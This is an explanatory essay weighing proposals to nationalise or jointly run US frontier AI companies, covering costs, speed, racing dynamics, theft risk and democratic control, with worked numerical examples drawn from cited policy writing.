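The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders propose nationalising OpenAI and Anthropic only if investors give up on them. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, they argue that useful AI companies could go bankrupt because a leading model loses its value within months and competitors give away models nearly as good. They would turn the firms' research side into national laboratories and run the data centres like public utilities.

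Waiting for the companies to fail would make them much cheaper to buy. But if free models are only a few months behind, it is less obvious why the public needs these particular companies. Schneier and Nathan Sanders answer that the firms have talented staff and products that many people would miss. They also propose bringing pay into line with the civil service, which could drive those staff away if other firms were still hiring.

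The US government has taken control of failing firms before. In 2008 it replaced the leaders of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and gained the right to buy 79.9% of their common shares. Officials described the arrangement as temporary, but both companies were still under government control more than 15 years later.

### A project shared among allies

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a partnership between the United States, other democracies and leading companies. The partners would pool their money and carry out the largest training runs at shared sites with strict security. Allies would have bargaining power because a Dutch company makes essential chipmaking machines and a Taiwanese company makes most of the advanced chips.

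Supporters of shared AI projects often use the CERN physics laboratory as a model. Belfield prefers the F-35 fighter programme, because AI has military uses that particle physics lacks. Countries that paid more towards the F-35 received more of its technology and earlier deliveries. He admits that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

Belfield ranked three kinds of project on seven qualities, with 1 as the best.

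| | Private | National | Allied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Free of harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

If every quality counts equally, the allied project wins easily with a total of 10, and the other two tie at 16. But these totals rest on one researcher's judgements, and racing and peacefulness overlap so much that including both partly counts the same concern twice. Feasibility also differs from the other qualities, because a project that never starts has none of their benefits.

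The proposal also assumes that progress will keep requiring larger training runs. Belfield says his scheme would be much less attractive if researchers found cheaper methods or could spread training across many sites. He expected that one company might struggle to afford a run costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Investors have since been more willing to fund training than he expected.

### After the November 2026 elections

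Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and the Associated Press expects them to attempt new AI laws in 2027 (*Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, 2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts 56 Democratic seats in the Senate and at least 250 in the House. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto would take 67 there and 290 in the House. Wiblin thinks the rules with the best chance of passing are better protection against theft, controls on chip exports and reports of serious incidents, none of which requires public ownership.

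Bernie Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in a Senate speech in December. The New Republic's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI to Be a "National Emergency"* notes that he had already introduced his public-ownership bill. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* says he promised to revive a different bill in January. That bill would pause advanced AI development until regulators set safety requirements, and permanently ban systems that exceed the human brain in most functions.

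Federal shareholdings in private companies have grown without Congress. The Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, counted about 20 stakes in June 2026 and 41 in its latest analysis, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Trump was reportedly also considering a federal stake in the chipmaker Nvidia, although he had said in November that he was worried about legal problems. Some Democrats want to investigate the existing stakes.

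Investors do not seem to have rejected the AI firms yet, though Schneier and Nathan Sanders thought they might. Day (2026), in *I Actually Do Think It Was A Coup*, a polemic against closed AI models, says that Anthropic's initial public offering in November raised a record $81.3 billion. If that figure is right, the investor rejection that Schneier and Sanders's proposal depends on is a long way off. Other advocates would not wait. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction and wants the state to take over the firms now.

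### Would one project be faster?

Combining the firms would give one project more computing power than any of them has alone. Suppose three firms have equal amounts, and the largest training runs quadruple in size every year. Pooling would allow a run three times as large, which each firm would otherwise reach in about nine and a half months. This gain comes only once, and it would be lost if the merger delayed work by that long.

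A state takeover of AI companies would differ from the Manhattan Project, which people often cite as evidence that governments can move fast. General Leslie Groves, who directed the project, built new plants for a known target. He did not have to merge rival companies while they served customers, as a government taking over AI development might. The US government took five years to bring the El Capitan supercomputer into service, which is less encouraging about how fast it could move.

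Thierer, writing for the R Street Institute, expects government ownership to slow AI down because officials would have to choose which firms and technical solutions to support. The history of computing offers some evidence for his view, since MITI and DARPA both backed hardware that cheaper machines soon overtook. Nobody knows whether that history applies to AI, because further progress might need only bigger training runs, which would favor one large project, or it might depend on new ideas, which several competing firms are more likely to find.

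### Would it be safer?

Firms that fear losing to a rival have a reason to hurry their safety work. A single project would end that pressure within the United States but might increase it between countries. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a level of precaution *s* between 0 and 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's *s*. Precautions slow a team down, and dropping them all adds one unit to its capability.

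Suppose the leader takes precaution *s* and is ahead by Δ, and everyone knows the size of the lead. The follower can overtake by taking slightly less precaution than *s* − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it values the result at (1 − *e*)*s*, where *e* measures hostility. At *e* = 0 it does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers the leader's success as bad as a disaster. The follower will therefore try to overtake whenever *s* is greater than Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the most precaution the leader can take and still be sure of winning.

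The table applies this to an American firm with one American and one foreign rival. The numbers are invented, and those in each row are for whichever rival most limits the leader's precautions.

| | Leader's advantage (Δ) | Hostility (*e*) | Chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before a merger: American rival | 0.1 | 0.4 | 25% |
| After a merger: foreign rival, unchanged | 0.3 | 0.6 | 50% |
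| After a merger: foreign rival, faster and more hostile | 0.2 | 0.9 | 22% |

The merger doubles the chance of safety if the foreign rival does not react, but makes things slightly worse if it does. There is some reason to expect a reaction. According to the Cairo Review, Chinese analysts already see the links between American AI firms and the Pentagon as evidence that Washington puts security first. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warned that a rival might sabotage a national project before it succeeded.

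A government can also race against a competitor that has mostly stopped, as the United States did against Germany in developing the atomic bomb. Past technologies provide no good test of the model's main assumption, that whoever builds advanced AI first gains a decisive and lasting advantage.

### Would it be harder to steal?

A country that steals a finished model saves the cost of developing it. Belfield cites a 2024 RAND study that divided security into five levels, and says that no AI company had reached the third. Wiblin thinks it is entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing American models. A government project could vet its staff more strictly and guard its sites better than a company can.

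But governments have often failed to keep secrets. Soviet spies obtained atomic research from the Manhattan Project. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and criminals soon used one of them in a worldwide attack. The second case is closer to AI, because a model, like a hacking tool, is a file that a thief can copy.

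Having fewer AI projects could reduce the risk of theft even if each is no better protected. Suppose five firms each have a 10% chance of losing a model to spies in a given year. If those chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one firm loses a model. A single project would be slightly safer even if spies were four times as likely to succeed against it. But the advantage shrinks if the five firms share a weak point, such as a cloud provider. A thief who broke into the single project might also take everyone's best work at once.

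### Who would control the project?

*The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, objects to the state acting as customer, regulator and shareholder at the same time. It argues that AI that serves political power is a greater danger than AI that escapes human control. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned that a government with its own AI could watch citizens and make them conform.

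The proposed Nvidia stake shows how such conflicts can arise. CBS News reports that Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest. Even so, the government would be investing in a company whose exports it controls and whose rivals it regulates.

People who favour public control reply that a few unelected executives already make decisions that affect everyone. Belfield argues that AI may change society so much that its development needs democratic consent. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. This shows strong support for regulation, but not necessarily for state ownership.

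The AEC is useful evidence because it was a civilian agency answerable to elected politicians. In 1947 one of its officials ordered that documents about experiments on people stay secret if they might damage public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The public learned of the order only in the 1990s. A powerful congressional committee oversaw the agency, but it had only 18 members, and secrecy prevented most voters from judging the agency's work. A national AI project would probably need a lot of secrecy too, which would weaken the democratic consent that is supposed to justify it.

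Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought weighed many of these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They concluded that a single project would concentrate power more than several would, because no rival could check it. They found its effects on security and the race with China unclear. They also thought that how well a project was designed mattered more than the number of projects. Sharing control with allies might restore some checks, but only if those governments could see the work and refuse consent.

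### Would the country lose independent attempts?

A single project might commit everyone to the same mistake. Independent firms can also find faults in one another's work, as Amazon's warning about Fable 5 suggests. Past technologies support this argument better than most of the others, since Forrester's computer and Abelson's method of separating uranium both survived because a second funder disagreed with the first.

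China offers some evidence about AI itself. The Cairo Review argues that Beijing could take over its leading AI firms more easily than Washington could, but prefers to steer them through rules, contracts and access to computing. A takeover might drive away the researchers and slow the experiments that made the firms useful. Beijing may be wrong about these risks, and it can already get much of what it wants from the firms without owning them.

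A state can, however, own more than one competing team. In 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, partly because some scientists thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on the hydrogen bomb. Livermore's first tests failed, but it went on to design the warhead for the Navy's Polaris missile. The two laboratories competed on technical work for decades, although both depended on one government to decide what they should build.
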